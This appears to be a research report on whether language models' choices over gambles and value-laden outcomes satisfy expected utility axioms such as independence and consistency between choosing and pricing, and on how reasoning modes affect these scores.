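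A model that fails this question has probably misread the options, miscalculated or chosen based on the order in which they were listed. Its attitude to risk does not explain the failure. Fixing such errors is an improvement that matters for uses such as financial advice. But a higher score on questions like this one shows better reading and arithmetic, and gives no evidence about the disputed part of the independence axiom.

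### The Allais paradox

A harder test needs gambles on which many people do break the axiom. The economist Maurice Allais published the best-known example in 1953. *Regret theory, Allais' Paradox, and Savage's omelet* (Bardakhchyan and Allahverdyan, 2023) gives it with the prizes below, in millions of dollars. People choose between I and II, and then between III and IV.

| Lottery | Prize with probability 0.01 | Prize with probability 0.10 | Prize with probability 0.89 | Expected value |
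|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| II | 0 | 5 | 1 | 1.39 |
| III | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.11 |
| IV | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0.50 |

Most people choose I and IV. Within each pair, the 0.89 column is the same for both lotteries. Without that column, I is identical to III and II is identical to IV, so independence requires choosing either I and III or II and IV.

No utility function fits the usual choices. Someone who prefers I to II must have

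u(1) > 0.01u(0) + 0.89u(1) + 0.10u(5), and so 0.11u(1) > 0.01u(0) + 0.10u(5).

If she also prefers IV to III, then

0.90u(0) + 0.10u(5) > 0.89u(0) + 0.11u(1), and so 0.01u(0) + 0.10u(5) > 0.11u(1).

The two results contradict each other.

A careful chooser can still make the usual choices, I and IV. If she has r(p) = p² and square-root utility, Buchak's theory, extended to three prizes, gives I a value of 1, II about 0.99, III about 0.012 and IV about 0.022. She therefore picks I and IV without miscalculating. The choices may not involve independence at all. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) describes the philosopher Isaac Levi's account, in which the same pattern arises because the chooser cannot compare every pair of options. A model that chose I and IV would depart from expected utility theory, but we could not tell from the choices alone which axiom it violated.

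Bardakhchyan and Allahverdyan cite reports that the paradox may not appear when the prizes are smaller. They also report that most people choose consistently when the lotteries are split into columns that show the common part. This is a reason to expect thinking to help, since a model that writes out the cases could produce the same table.

### The common-ratio version

In a simpler version, people first choose between a sure $3,000 and an 80% chance of $4,000. They then choose between a 25% chance of $3,000 and a 20% chance of $4,000. In experiments that Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, 20% of people took the chance of $4,000 in the first choice and 65% did in the second. Expected utility theory doesn't allow this change, because the second choice only divides both chances of winning by four. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) writes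 each option in the second pair as a 25% chance of the corresponding option in the first pair and a 75% chance of nothing, which is the kind of mixture in the independence axiom.

Random choice can produce the same pattern as this effect or its opposite. The two options differ by $200 in expected value in the first choice but by only $50 in the second. Suppose a risk-neutral chooser follows the response curve that Tak and colleagues fit to risky choices, with τ = 0.01 and no general lean toward gambling. It would take the chance of $4,000 in 88% of first choices and 62% of second choices, although its underlying preference is the same. A noisy chooser who prefers the sure $3,000 would instead take the riskier option more often in the second choice, much as people do.

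*Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (2026) addresses this with two tests. The weak test counts any difference between the two frequencies, while the strong test requires the majority choice to change. Across the experiments it surveyed, almost 50% of participants showed a strong common-ratio effect or a strong effect in the reverse direction. For a language model sampled at temperature 1, the strong test is safer because a change in frequency alone could come from sampling.

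### What language models do with these gambles

Early models broke the axiom, but not always in the same way as people. *How Personality Traits Shape LLM Risk-Taking Behaviour* (2025) describes earlier research in which GPT-3 showed the certainty effect, which is the extra weight given to sure outcomes. Kahneman and Tversky used this effect to explain the usual Allais choices. *A Simple Test of Expected Utility Theory with GPT* gave the Allais lotteries to text-davinci-003, an early OpenAI model, and found violations in the opposite direction from people's. In the table above, that would mean choosing lotteries II and III.

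GPT-4 passed tests of the independence axiom in *Decision-Making Paradoxes in Humans vs Machines* (Nobandegani, Rish and Shultz, 2024), which used the common-ratio choices and a pair of choices modelled on Allais's. In the Allais pair, option A gave a 33% chance of $2,500 and option B a 34% chance of $2,400. Both options also gave a 66% chance of the same prize, which was nothing in one choice and $2,400 in the other. When that prize was nothing, 83% of people chose A. When it was $2,400, which made B a sure $2,400, only 18% chose A.

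GPT-4 picked the option with the higher expected value in all four choices, even when the expected values were as close as $2,409 and $2,400. It wrote out its reasoning each time, starting one answer with "To make a rational decision, I would calculate the expected value". When one option was certain, GPT-4 noted that a risk-averse person might prefer the sure amount, but still chose the gamble.

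The researchers set the temperature to zero, but GPT-4's answers still varied between runs. It made each reported choice more often than chance would predict (p < 0.01). The researchers acknowledge that the questions, which come from the 1979 experiments, may have been in its training data. A bigger limitation for this report's question is that GPT-4 always reasoned before choosing, so we can't tell how much the reasoning contributed.

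The same paper suggests that GPT-4 passed by calculating expected values rather than by recognising that a common part is irrelevant. Nobandegani and colleagues also gave it the Ellsberg paradox, in which an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Offered $100 for drawing red or $100 for drawing yellow, GPT-4 bet on red. Offered $100 for red or black, or $100 for yellow or black, it bet on yellow or black. This pair of bets violates expected utility theory. Black wins under both options in the second choice, so by the same logic as independence it should not affect the decision. GPT-4 reasoned in writing but argued, wrongly, that yellow or black gave it a better chance because 60 balls always win, although the number of red or black balls could be anything from 30 to 90. When the researchers told it that events common to both options can be ignored,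 it bet consistently.

In newer experiments with Allais questions, models mostly imitate or predict people. In *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026), Claude Opus 4.5, with thinking always on, predicted the choices of 267 people, including those on common-ratio questions. In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026), six models answered an Allais question as simulated versions of individual people, and the models' answers barely correlated with those people's own (0.02 to 0.08). Neither experiment measures what the model itself would choose.

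### The missing comparison

Nobody appears to have given the Allais or common-ratio choices to the same model with thinking on and off, so we don't know whether thinking improves compliance with independence on the questions that make the axiom controversial.

The nearest experiment tested framing. In *An Analysis of AI Decision under Risk*, Payne (2025) gave Claude Sonnet 4 seven scenarios, with thinking on and off, and ran each condition 25 times. Every scenario offered three options with equal expected value, and had one version about gains and another about losses. Payne scored choices from 0 for the safe option to 2 for the riskiest. In a sports scenario, the average score was higher in the loss version than in the gain version, by 1.80 points without thinking and 1.68 with it. In a border dispute, the differences were 0.64 and 0.56. The largest change was in a business merger, where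 the difference went from +0.08 without thinking to −0.24 with it.

So thinking did little to remove the effect of framing. That effect isn't clear evidence of irrationality, because the two versions often described different situations. In the sports scenario, the team was level in one version and 15 points behind with two minutes left in the other, and a team that far behind has good reason to take risks. The options had equal expected values, so calculating them could not settle the choice. Across all the models he tested, Payne found no significant correlation between calculating expected values and the size of the framing effect.

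An Allais test with money prizes would probably be easy for a thinking model that maximises expected value. It would choose II and IV and pass, as the algebra guarantees. A harder version would set the two expected values equal, for example by offering a sure $3,000 against a 75% chance of $4,000, and then divide both probabilities by four. A model that switched from one prize to the other in most runs, in both orders of the options, would be responding to something other than expected value. Using prizes with no stated price would make the test harder still, because the model would have to value them itself before calculating anything.

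## Values compared without numbers, with reasoning on and off

Many choices come without payoffs or probabilities, so a model cannot make them by calculating expected value. *Utility Engineering* reported that language models still have coherent preferences over outcomes as different as receiving a coffee mug and the discovery of a new particle, and that this coherence increases with scale. Ajayi and colleagues tested this by improving one outcome step by step, and concluded that the earlier work had overstated how coherent the preferences are. They also found that models were less incoherent when they reasoned first. But most of that gain came from one family of models, and a model can also score well on their main measure if its choices never change as the outcome improves.

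### Fitting utilities to forced choices

In *Utility Engineering*, researchers wrote short descriptions of 500 outcomes and had 23 models make forced choices between pairs of them, with no written reasoning. Each model compared about 9,000 of the 124,750 possible pairs, ten times in each order.

To turn these choices into utilities, the researchers assumed that an outcome's utility varies from call to call around a mean μ, with variance σ². The chance of choosing x over y is then

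P(x ≻ y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. If x has a mean of 1, y has a mean of 0 and both have a standard deviation of 0.5, the model should choose x 92% of the time. The researchers looked for the means and variances that best matched the observed choices, and used them to predict choices they had left out of the fitting.

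These predictions were right 92.0% of the time for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and 50.3% of the time for a simulated chooser that answered at random. They were more accurate for models with higher scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam (correlation 0.76). In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle. The researchers also offered the models lotteries over the outcomes. The gap between a lottery's fitted utility and its expected utility was smaller in models with higher MMLU scores (correlation −0.87).

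Size may matter less in newer models. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* repeated the fitting on seven of them, and the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 reached a held-out accuracy of 93.6%, only two points below the best.

Forced choices can also create some of the preferences that appear in the fitted utilities. *Utility Engineering* reported that GPT-4o's utilities implied a trade of roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) asked about the same countries using rating scales. Scores were more uniform across countries when the scale had a neutral midpoint, but a ranking reappeared when the midpoint was removed. Some of the apparent ranking of lives may therefore come from how a model breaks ties when it can't rate lives as equal.

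The first version of *Utility Engineering* includes an example of such a tie. Offered $3,000 or a car, GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders. It always chose the money when the sum was $10,000 and always chose the car when the sum was $1,000. The researchers interpret "always A" as a sign of indifference, and support this by showing that pooling the two orders makes the fitted utilities more accurate. But a preferential gap would produce the same answers. Adding one dollar to the $3,000 could distinguish indifference from a gap, but the example includes only large changes in the sum.

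### Ladders of better and better outcomes

Ajayi and colleagues tested whether such preferences carry over to new cases. If a model prefers A to B, it should normally also prefer an improved version of A to B. The team took outcomes from *Utility Engineering* and had Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, write three worse and three better versions of each. Each outcome then had seven versions, ordered from worst to best, with the original in the middle.

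One of their ladders, shown in the slides by Ajayi and colleagues, describes ten minutes of a person's happiness. The lowest rung is a faint flicker of contentment, the third is a mild, low-key happiness, and the fourth is "happy". The sixth matches the happiest the person has ever been, and the seventh exceeds it. The model compares each rung with the same alternative, such as saving one alligator from death, in 20 trials. If its values are coherent, a rung's win rate (the share of trials in which the model picks it) should never fall as the happiness increases.

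Suppose the third rung, mild happiness, beats saving the alligator in 60% of trials, but the fourth, ordinary happiness, does so in only 40%. By majority choice, the model prefers mild happiness to saving the alligator, and saving the alligator to ordinary happiness. These preferences form a cycle because, when asked directly, the model prefers ordinary happiness to mild happiness. The curve for GLM-4.5 Hybrid, a Chinese model that can answer with or without reasoning, had two such dips, from the third rung to the fourth and from the sixth to the seventh.

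The argument works only if the win rate dips below 50%. If it falls from 90% to 80%, the model still prefers both rungs to the alligator in most trials, so its majority choices contain no cycle. Choosing an option less often after it was improved is still odd, but a trader would find that harder to exploit.

The argument also requires that the models prefer each rung to the one below. In direct comparisons between two rungs of the same ladder, they picked the higher one 97.3% of the time on average. Before the experiment, Ajayi and colleagues had GPT-5.5 check 146 ladders in three ways, and kept the 100 that passed all three. The check on whether each step changed only the intended property was lenient, because inconclusive results counted as passes. Only 9 of the 146 ladders passed it outright, and another 115 were inconclusive.

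On the happiness ladder, the top rung adds involuntary laughter or tears, which might make it less appealing, and the fourth rung keeps the short original wording while the rungs on either side are much longer. GLM-4.5 Hybrid's two dips came at these two rungs. That could be a coincidence, but a model that reacts to such details can produce a dip without having inconsistent views about happiness.

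### Scores with reasoning off and on

Each of the 100 ladders was compared with 30 fixed alternatives, which gives 3,000 seven-point curves per model. Six models were tested both with reasoning off and with it on. The main score, strict monotonicity, is the share of curves that rise or stay level from each rung to the next. The table also gives the share of curves with a statistically significant upward trend.

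| Model | Strictly monotone, off | Strictly monotone, on | Upward trend, off | Upward trend, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 (standard) | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% | 63.5% | 58.0% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% | 89.6% | 74.3% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% | 79.1% | 75.8% |

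The three GPT-5.4 models gained between 17 and 33 points. The scores of the other three, each from a different developer, changed by +4, +2 and −9 points, an average loss of about one point. The models that gained most also started with the lowest scores. Reasoning may therefore help mainly where immediate answers are poor, or its benefit may be specific to GPT-5.4. Because only the GPT-5.4 family improved by a large amount, the data can't separate these explanations.

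Ajayi and colleagues conclude that reasoning matters more than size, because Nano with reasoning on scored higher than the standard model with reasoning off. Mini also scored higher than the standard model, whether reasoning was on or off. They suggest that small models may become more coherent when trained on the outputs of larger ones, but did not test this.

Their scores conflict less with *Utility Engineering* than they first appear to. A curve has six steps and fails if any step goes down. If each step went the right way 92% of the time, independently of the others, only 61% of the curves would pass, which is close to the average score of 59.5% across all 16 model settings. A model can therefore be quite predictable from one choice to the next and still fail many curves.

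### Religion, personal freedom and living things

The gains also varied by subject. For the standard GPT-5.4, reasoning raised strict monotonicity from 56% to 90% on ladders about life and species, but only from 7% to 10% on religion. Mini improved from 58% to 86% on global politics and from 29% to 36% on personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues argue that reasoning helps a model apply values it already has but does not create them. They suggest that the models reproduce real disagreement about religion and freedom in the training data.

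The samples are too small to support many of these comparisons. After the checks, only one ladder about religion, three about personal freedom, and four about life and species remained. Each ladder yields 30 curves, so the rise from 7% to 10% on religion means three curves passed instead of two. Opus 4.6's rise from 43% to 47% on the same ladder is also one extra curve.

The high scores on life and species may also reflect high stakes. A model might choose an outcome that concerns lives over a minor alternative on every rung. All seven win rates would then be 100%, and the curve would pass without showing whether the model prefers some rungs to others.

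### Flat curves

Any flat curve passes for the same reason. If the fixed alternative were saving a child from a terminal illness, most people would refuse to trade it for ten minutes of anyone's happiness, however intense, so the happiness option would have a win rate of 0% on every rung. Those answers are coherent, but they provide no evidence about how the same people would respond to a choice they found closer.

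A model that always answers "A" also produces a flat curve, with a pooled win rate of 50% on every rung and strict monotonicity of 100%. None of the models did this throughout, since that would have produced a score of only 50% on direct comparisons between rungs. But a model could still answer "A" whenever a rung and the fixed alternative seemed about equally good, as GPT-4o did with the $3,000 and the car.

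*Coherence Under Commitment* (2026) describes a similar loophole in tests of logic. It proves that a model with no reasoning ability can be perfectly coherent by giving a statement and its negation the same probability of at most one half. In the paper's experiments, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model violated the rules of logic less often than a 1-billion-parameter one because it abstained more, rather than because it reasoned better.

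Flat curves seem to account for a good part of Opus 4.6's top score. With reasoning on, 80.1% of its curves were monotone but only 58.0% had a significant upward trend, so at least 22.1% were monotone without a significant rise, meaning flat or nearly flat. With reasoning off, the corresponding minimum is 12.5%. Ajayi and colleagues note that Opus 4.6's average curve is notably flat, although the model ranks the rungs correctly more than 98% of the time when it compares them directly.

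The share of curves with a significant upward trend fell in all six models when reasoning was on, including the three with large gains in monotonicity. So reasoning may have raised monotonicity scores partly by making models choose the same side of a comparison at every rung. That can't be its only effect, because in GPT-5.4 Nano monotonicity rose by 33 points while the share of upward trends fell by 9. Many curves that already had an upward trend probably lost their dips too.

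In a separate experiment, *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) measured how far the context of a prompt shifts a model's values. With chain of thought, the overall size of these shifts fell from 1.58 to 1.39, or about 12%, although sensitivity to risk increased. Reasoning also changed the values themselves, and the weight given to pleasure and achievement increased most. A test of strict monotonicity would not detect such a change, because a model can move from one coherent set of values to another.

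### Chance dips

A coherent chooser whose curve rises can still fail by chance. For example, its true win rates might climb from 35% on the lowest rung to 65% on the highest, in steps of five points. If it draws each of its 20 answers per rung independently, it has only about a 4% chance of producing a curve without a dip. A chooser that always refuses the trade produces a flat curve and passes every time. If reasoning made answers more decisive without changing what the model preferred on average, the score would rise.

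The experiment had less randomness than this example, because Ajayi and colleagues set the temperature to zero. Ten calls with the options in the same order should then give nearly the same answer, at least when the model writes no reasoning. Most win rates would be close to 0%, 50% or 100%, and many dips would come from sensitivity to wording or position rather than from chance. The 20 trials may also hold little more information than two, one for each order. The test for upward trends treats them as separate observations, so it probably finds too many significant trends.

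Ajayi and colleagues ran two further analyses to check whether their score was too strict. One found, for each curve, the closest curve that never changes direction. These fitted curves accounted for 93% of the variation in win rates on average, so most curves had only small dips. With reasoning on, the figure rose from 85% to 93% for Nano and from 93% to 96% for both Mini and Opus 4.6, but fell slightly for Nemotron and GLM-4.5 Hybrid. However, the analysis accepted falling curves as well as rising ones. A coherent but noisy chooser would also produce small dips, so a good fit makes it harder to interpret each failure as a real cycle.

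In the other analysis, the researchers fitted a formula to 80% of the pairings between a rung and an alternative, using the rung's position and the identity of the alternative, and used it to predict the choices in the remaining 20%. They scored the predictions by AUC, the chance that a trial in which the model chose the ladder's outcome gets a higher predicted probability of that choice than a trial in which it didn't. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The average was 0.918, compared with 0.664 when the researchers shuffled the rungs' positions. The rungs' positions therefore influence the models' choices in a way that carries over to new pairings.

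Reasoning raised the AUC in all six models, most in Nano, where it rose from 0.854 to 0.943. But Nano's AUC with shuffled rungs also rose, from 0.615 to 0.679. Most of Nano's improvement therefore came from the alternatives, because it became easier to predict which of them the ladder's outcome would beat, regardless of the rung. The gap between real and shuffled rungs widened in four models and narrowed in Mini and Nemotron. This analysis shows that the models didn't ignore the ladders, but it doesn't show whether reasoning removed real cycles or made the models less responsive to the rungs.

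Ajayi and colleagues also describe two checks for dips caused by chance. One resamples the trials to see how often a curve would pass, and the other counts only dips too large for the margins of error to explain. They report no results from either check, so nobody yet knows how many of the failures would remain after tests that separate noise from inconsistent pairwise choices.

### The same question in both modes

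The prompt changed along with the reasoning setting. With reasoning off, the models had to respond with only "A" or "B". With reasoning on, the prompt told them to take their time to reason through the question before answering. The scores therefore measure the combined effect of the setting and the instruction.

With reasoning on, the GPT-5.4 models could use at most 150 or 200 tokens per reply, while the other models could use 3,000. The largest gains thus came from the models with the least room to reason. If some replies reached the limit before giving an answer, the researchers would have excluded them, and the remaining trials might have been easier.

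In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026), five models judged each of 100 moral scenarios using the same prompt, three times with thinking off or minimal and three times with it on. The prompt asked for the verdict before a short justification, so the justification could not affect the verdict. Thinking changed the majority verdict in 1% of scenarios for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, 6% for GPT-5.5, 8% for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 9% for Qwen3.5.

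Thinking made little difference to consistency on one of Madur's tests and somewhat more on another. The first test presented ten scenarios in two wordings each. Claude and DeepSeek each gave both wordings the same verdict in all ten scenarios without thinking and in nine with it, and the other three models each scored the same with thinking as without it. The second test presented another ten scenarios in three versions that differed only in details such as a person's nationality or religion. Three of the five models were more consistent on this test with thinking, and none were less consistent. DeepSeek's verdicts differed between versions in three of the ten scenarios without thinking and in one with it.

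With ten scenarios per test, one changed verdict moves a score by ten points, so these differences could easily be due to chance. Some models also used little of the thinking they were allowed. Claude averaged 33 reasoning tokens per call, compared with 532 for Gemini and 2,639 for Qwen3.5, but Gemini changed its verdicts no more often than Claude. The test with two wordings had little room for improvement, because every model already gave matching verdicts on at least nine of the ten pairs without extra thinking.

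## Choosing a gamble against pricing it, at low and high reasoning settings

Someone can show which of two gambles they prefer by picking one or by pricing each. If both answers come from the same preferences, the gamble they pick should also get the higher price. People often break this rule, and so do language models. In 2026, a researcher posted a preregistered experiment with four models online as work in progress. The rate of mismatches between choices and prices was 48.4% at the lowest reasoning settings and 30.7% at the highest.

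### Lichtenstein and Slovic's experiments with people

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, offered people pairs of bets with about the same expected value. In one pair, the safer bet gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The riskier bet gave a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Their expected values are $3.95 and $3.94.

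In the first experiment, 173 male students chose between a safer bet and a long shot in each pair. About an hour later, they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. They chose the safer bet 51% of the time but priced it higher only 12% of the time. Of the 173 students, 127 priced the long shot higher in every pair where they had chosen the safer bet. Choosing one bet but pricing the other higher is called a preference reversal. 83% of the students never made the opposite reversal, choosing the long shot but pricing the safer bet higher.

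In the second experiment, participants named the most they would pay for a bet instead of a selling price, and classic reversals became less common. In the third, 14 students played for real money. After a student named a selling price, a roulette wheel determined a counteroffer. If the counteroffer was at least as high as the student's price, the student sold the bet for the counteroffer amount. Otherwise, the student played the bet. Under this rule, the best strategy is to name exactly what the bet is worth to you. The students also answered every question three times, with a reminder of their earlier answers before the last round. They still made classic reversals in 32% of cases.

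### What a reversal contradicts

Suppose someone chooses the safer bet over the long shot but prices the safer bet at $3.50 and the long shot at $5. If these prices are her certainty equivalents, she finds each bet exactly as good as its price. She prefers $5 to $3.50, so by transitivity she should prefer the long shot, which contradicts her choice.

So either her preferences are intransitive, or her prices do not match the choices she would make between each bet and a sure sum. The second possibility violates procedure invariance, the assumption that preferences do not depend on how they are asked about. *Preference Reversal* (Braga, 2003) notes that either would be a major departure from the traditional theory of rational choice.

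Offering her a sure $4 could tell the two explanations apart. If she takes the long shot over $4, and $4 over the safer bet, her three choices form a cycle. If she takes $4 over the long shot, $5 was too high a price for it. In people, the evidence mostly points to pricing as the cause. *Preference reversal in quantum decision theory* (2015) describes research from 1990 which concluded that procedure invariance fails because people give payoffs more weight when pricing than when choosing. Loomes and Pogrebna also found that intransitive choices were not the main cause of reversals, and that choosing and pricing each followed its own regular pattern.

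A model could therefore satisfy all four axioms when it chooses between gambles, be just as consistent when it prices them, and still produce preference reversals. Testing for reversals checks whether the model has a single set of preferences, which the axioms assume.

Reversals can also cost money. An experimenter could sell the woman the long shot for $5, let her swap it for the safer bet, and buy that back for $3.50. She would then have no bet and $1.50 less than she started with. Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed 11 of the students in the third experiment and urged them to resolve their reversals. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, three did so only after hearing how such a trading cycle would work, and two refused.

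### How much noise can explain

Random error produces some mismatches even in someone with fixed preferences. Lichtenstein and Slovic tested a model in which each person has one true preference but sometimes errs, at one rate when choosing and another when pricing. The version that came closest to their data implied that both kinds of mismatch would be equally common. In the first experiment, one kind occurred in 42.5% of cases and the other in 3.1%.

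O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise*, worked out more generally what stable preferences allow. They assumed that errors are as likely to be too high as too low, but that choosing and pricing may be noisy to different degrees. Someone who truly prefers the safer bet will then choose it more than half the time and price it higher more than half the time, though the two rates may differ. For example, she could choose it 95% of the time and price it higher 55% of the time if her prices are very noisy. Under these assumptions, a stable preference can't explain choosing it 80% of the time but pricing it higher only 35% of the time, because the second rate is below half.

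Results from groups of people are harder to interpret. The 51% and 12% in Lichtenstein and Slovic's first experiment could in principle come from students who nearly all preferred the long shot, priced it higher, and chose almost at random. However, the students rated the strength of their preferences at 2.94 on average on a scale from 1 to 4, which suggests that their choices were not close to random.

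Even under their strictest assumptions for this kind of comparison, O'Donoghue and colleagues could reject stable preferences in only 20% of 323 earlier experiments. They then analysed newer data that linked each person's choices and prices. Assuming also that preferences and errors follow normal distributions, they rejected stable preferences in about 80% of 84 groups of experiments. But people were more cautious when choosing than when pricing in only about half of the groups, so this pattern may be less universal than the early studies suggested.

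Researchers can measure both rates for a single language model on a single pair of gambles, which is rarely possible with people.

### The experiment with four models

The 2026 experiment tested Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and DeepSeek V4-Pro, each at its lowest and highest reasoning setting. The gambles were 28 pairs of a safer bet and a long shot, plus eight pairs in which one gamble dominated the other. For each pair, the researcher asked three questions in separate sessions: which gamble the model preferred, its selling price for the first, and its selling price for the second. The researcher asked each question ten times in each of three formats, for 25,920 calls in all.

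The table shows results for the main format, which gave probabilities as decimals, next to results from people. "Classic" means choosing the safer bet but pricing the long shot higher.

| | Classic | Opposite | All mismatches | Classic minus opposite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, selling prices, imaginary bets | 42.5% | 3.1% | 45.6% | 39.4 points |
| People, buying prices, imaginary bets | 27.1% | 12.7% | 39.8% | 14.4 points |
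| People, selling prices, real bets | 32.1% | 4.8% | 36.9% | 27.3 points |
| Models, lowest reasoning settings | 38.9% | 9.5% | 48.4% | 29.4 points |
| Models, highest reasoning settings | 25.4% | 5.3% | 30.7% | 20.1 points |

The last column gives the fairest comparison between people and models. It is the share of choices that went to the safer bet minus the share of cases in which that bet got the higher price, so it does not depend on how individual choices and prices are paired. The classic pattern is to choose the safer bet but put a higher price on the other one. By this measure, the models at their highest reasoning settings leaned that way somewhat less than the people who played for real money, though the bets and instructions differed.

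All four models had fewer mismatches at the highest reasoning setting. Claude improved most and GPT-5.5 least. Mismatches were rare on the dominance checks, so the models could evidently read the gambles and compare them when they did not have to trade probability against payoff. But those pairs are also easier, because a rough estimate is enough to get both the choice and the prices right.

Several other explanations are unlikely. Each gamble appeared first equally often, so a simple preference for one position cannot be the cause. The researcher mixed calls to the different providers together, and only nine replies could not be read as an answer.

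### How the score works

Let c be the share of choices that go to the safer bet, and v the share of price comparisons in which the safer bet gets the higher price, with ties counted as half. The inconsistency rate is

c(1 − v) + (1 − c)v.

The reversal rate is the chance that a randomly drawn choice and a randomly drawn pair of prices disagree. If a model chooses the safer bet 80% of the time and prices it higher 35% of the time, the rate is 0.8 × 0.65 + 0.2 × 0.35 = 0.59. The first product, 0.52, is the rate of reversals in the classic direction, where the model chooses the safer bet but prices the riskier one higher.

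The same formula penalises randomness. A model that chooses the safer bet 70% of the time and also prices it higher 70% of the time scores 0.42, although its choices and prices favour that bet equally often. If both shares rise to 95%, the score falls to 0.095.

The researcher therefore also reported a lower bound on disagreement, the difference between c and v. In the first example it is 0.80 − 0.35 = 0.45, so at least 45% of the answers must disagree no matter how they are paired. In the experiment, the average lower bound fell from 34.2% at the lowest reasoning settings to 27.1% at the highest.

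The inconsistency rate fell by 17.7 points, but the lower bound fell by only 7.1. The other 10.6 points, or 60% of the improvement, came from models giving the same answer more often when a question was repeated. Reasoning therefore did more to steady the models' answers than to bring their choices and prices into agreement, though steadier answers are still useful to someone who asks only once.

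Even the lower bound is noisy, because each share comes from so few answers. By a rough calculation, a model that chose and priced completely at random, ten times per question, would show an average bound of about 16% instead of zero. Part of the fall in the bound could therefore also come from steadier answers. But 27.1% is well above 16%, so some real disagreement between choosing and pricing remained.

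### Gambles with equal expected value

The score has a more serious problem when the two gambles have the same expected value. For example, an 80% chance of $10 and a 25% chance of $32 are both worth $8. A model that maximises expected value is indifferent between them and might always pick the safer one to break the tie. If it does, and prices both at $8, then c is 1 and v is 0.5, so its inconsistency rate and its lower bound are both 0.5. The score counts all of this inconsistency as being in the classic direction, although the model's answers do not conflict.

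This problem could affect the experiment because some of its pairs had nearly equal expected values, while others modestly favoured one gamble. If half of the pairs were exact ties, a perfect expected-value maximiser with this habit would score 25% overall, not far from the 30.7% the models scored at their highest settings. Ties can't explain the whole result, because the models often priced the long shot higher after choosing the safer bet. But the headline rates combine all 28 pairs, so they don't show how much ties contributed.

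The researcher also counted prices within 25 cents of each other as ties, to avoid treating rounding as a preference. This can penalise a consistent model too. If the long shot's prize is $32.80 instead of $32, it is worth $8.20. An expected-value maximiser always picks it and prices it 20 cents higher than the other gamble, but the prices count as a tie, so the score is again 0.5.

Reasoning may produce more exact calculations and therefore more tied prices, so the score could hide part of the improvement from the low to the high setting. A fairer analysis would report unequal pairs separately and count a tied price as compatible with either choice.

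A low score does not show good judgment either. A model that always chose the larger prize and priced every gamble at half its prize would score zero, even though it would prefer a 1% chance of $30 to a 90% chance of $25. Collins and James (2015) argue similarly that fewer reversals in people show only that prices match choices better, and that behaviour with more errors can produce fewer reversals.

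### Why models might choose one gamble and price the other higher

Lichtenstein and Slovic suggested that people who name a price start from the amount they could win and adjust it downward, usually by too little, while a choice has no such starting point. One student defended his price for a long shot by pointing out that it was less than half the prize, although his chance of winning was only 7 in 36. In the second experiment, more people priced the long shot above the safer bet when its prize was larger relative to the safer bet's (correlation 0.55). The same ratio had almost no correlation with how many people chose the safer bet (−0.03).

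The researcher who ran the model experiment thinks that, similarly, asking a model for a selling price may draw its attention to the payoffs, while asking it to choose may draw its attention to the probabilities. One could test this by asking for a probability instead of a price, such as what chance of winning $10 would be as good as a 25% chance of winning $32. If the unit of the answer matters, the models' apparent preferences should shift.

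*Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024) instead attributes reversals to the difficulty of comparing the options. Its experiments found the same pattern with delayed payments. People mostly chose the option with the shorter delay, but on average valued the one with the longer delay more. On this account, written reasoning should help, because a model that calculates expected values can compare the options easily. It is less clear why so many mismatches would remain at the highest settings, unless the models often did not finish that calculation or did not act on it.

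Models may also have learned the pattern from their training data. Psychologists and economists have written about these gambles for more than fifty years, and a model that recognises the set-up might reproduce the usual human answers. Gambles in an unfamiliar form would help to test this. Alternatively, a model may have several ways of answering, each coherent in itself, and the wording of the question may change how often it uses each.

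Spending more time on a choice does not by itself prevent reversals in people. Alós–Ferrer, Granić and colleagues (2015), in *Preference Reversals*, found that choices that ended in a reversal took significantly longer than the others. These choices were probably harder, so the finding does not mean that deliberation causes reversals. A model may also write more when the gambles are close, so comparing long and short reasoning within one setting could be misleading.

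### Limits of the comparison and related evidence

Each question had its own session, so the result describes the distribution of answers across sessions, whereas Lichtenstein and Slovic observed reversals in the same person. Separate sessions are realistic for a company that uses a model to recommend options in one place and set prices in another. Asking both questions in one session, in varying order, would show whether the model still gives conflicting answers, although it might avoid the conflict simply by setting its prices to match the choice it had just made.

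The reasoning setting also changes several things at once, and each provider controls what those are. Visible replies averaged 452 tokens at the highest settings, up from 47, so the models may have benefited from explaining themselves in the reply as well as from any hidden reasoning. But Gemini's mismatches fell even though its visible replies got slightly shorter, from 52 tokens to 48, so longer visible replies can't be the whole explanation.

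The experiment does not seem to have been replicated yet. In the closest related work, *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) tested six models on flights, apartments and hotels. They described a person's priorities and asked for the most that person would pay for each item, and how much the price of one offer would have to change to make it as good as another. If a model values one flight at $300 and another at $360, and both cost $250, the second's price should have to rise by $60 to make them equally good.

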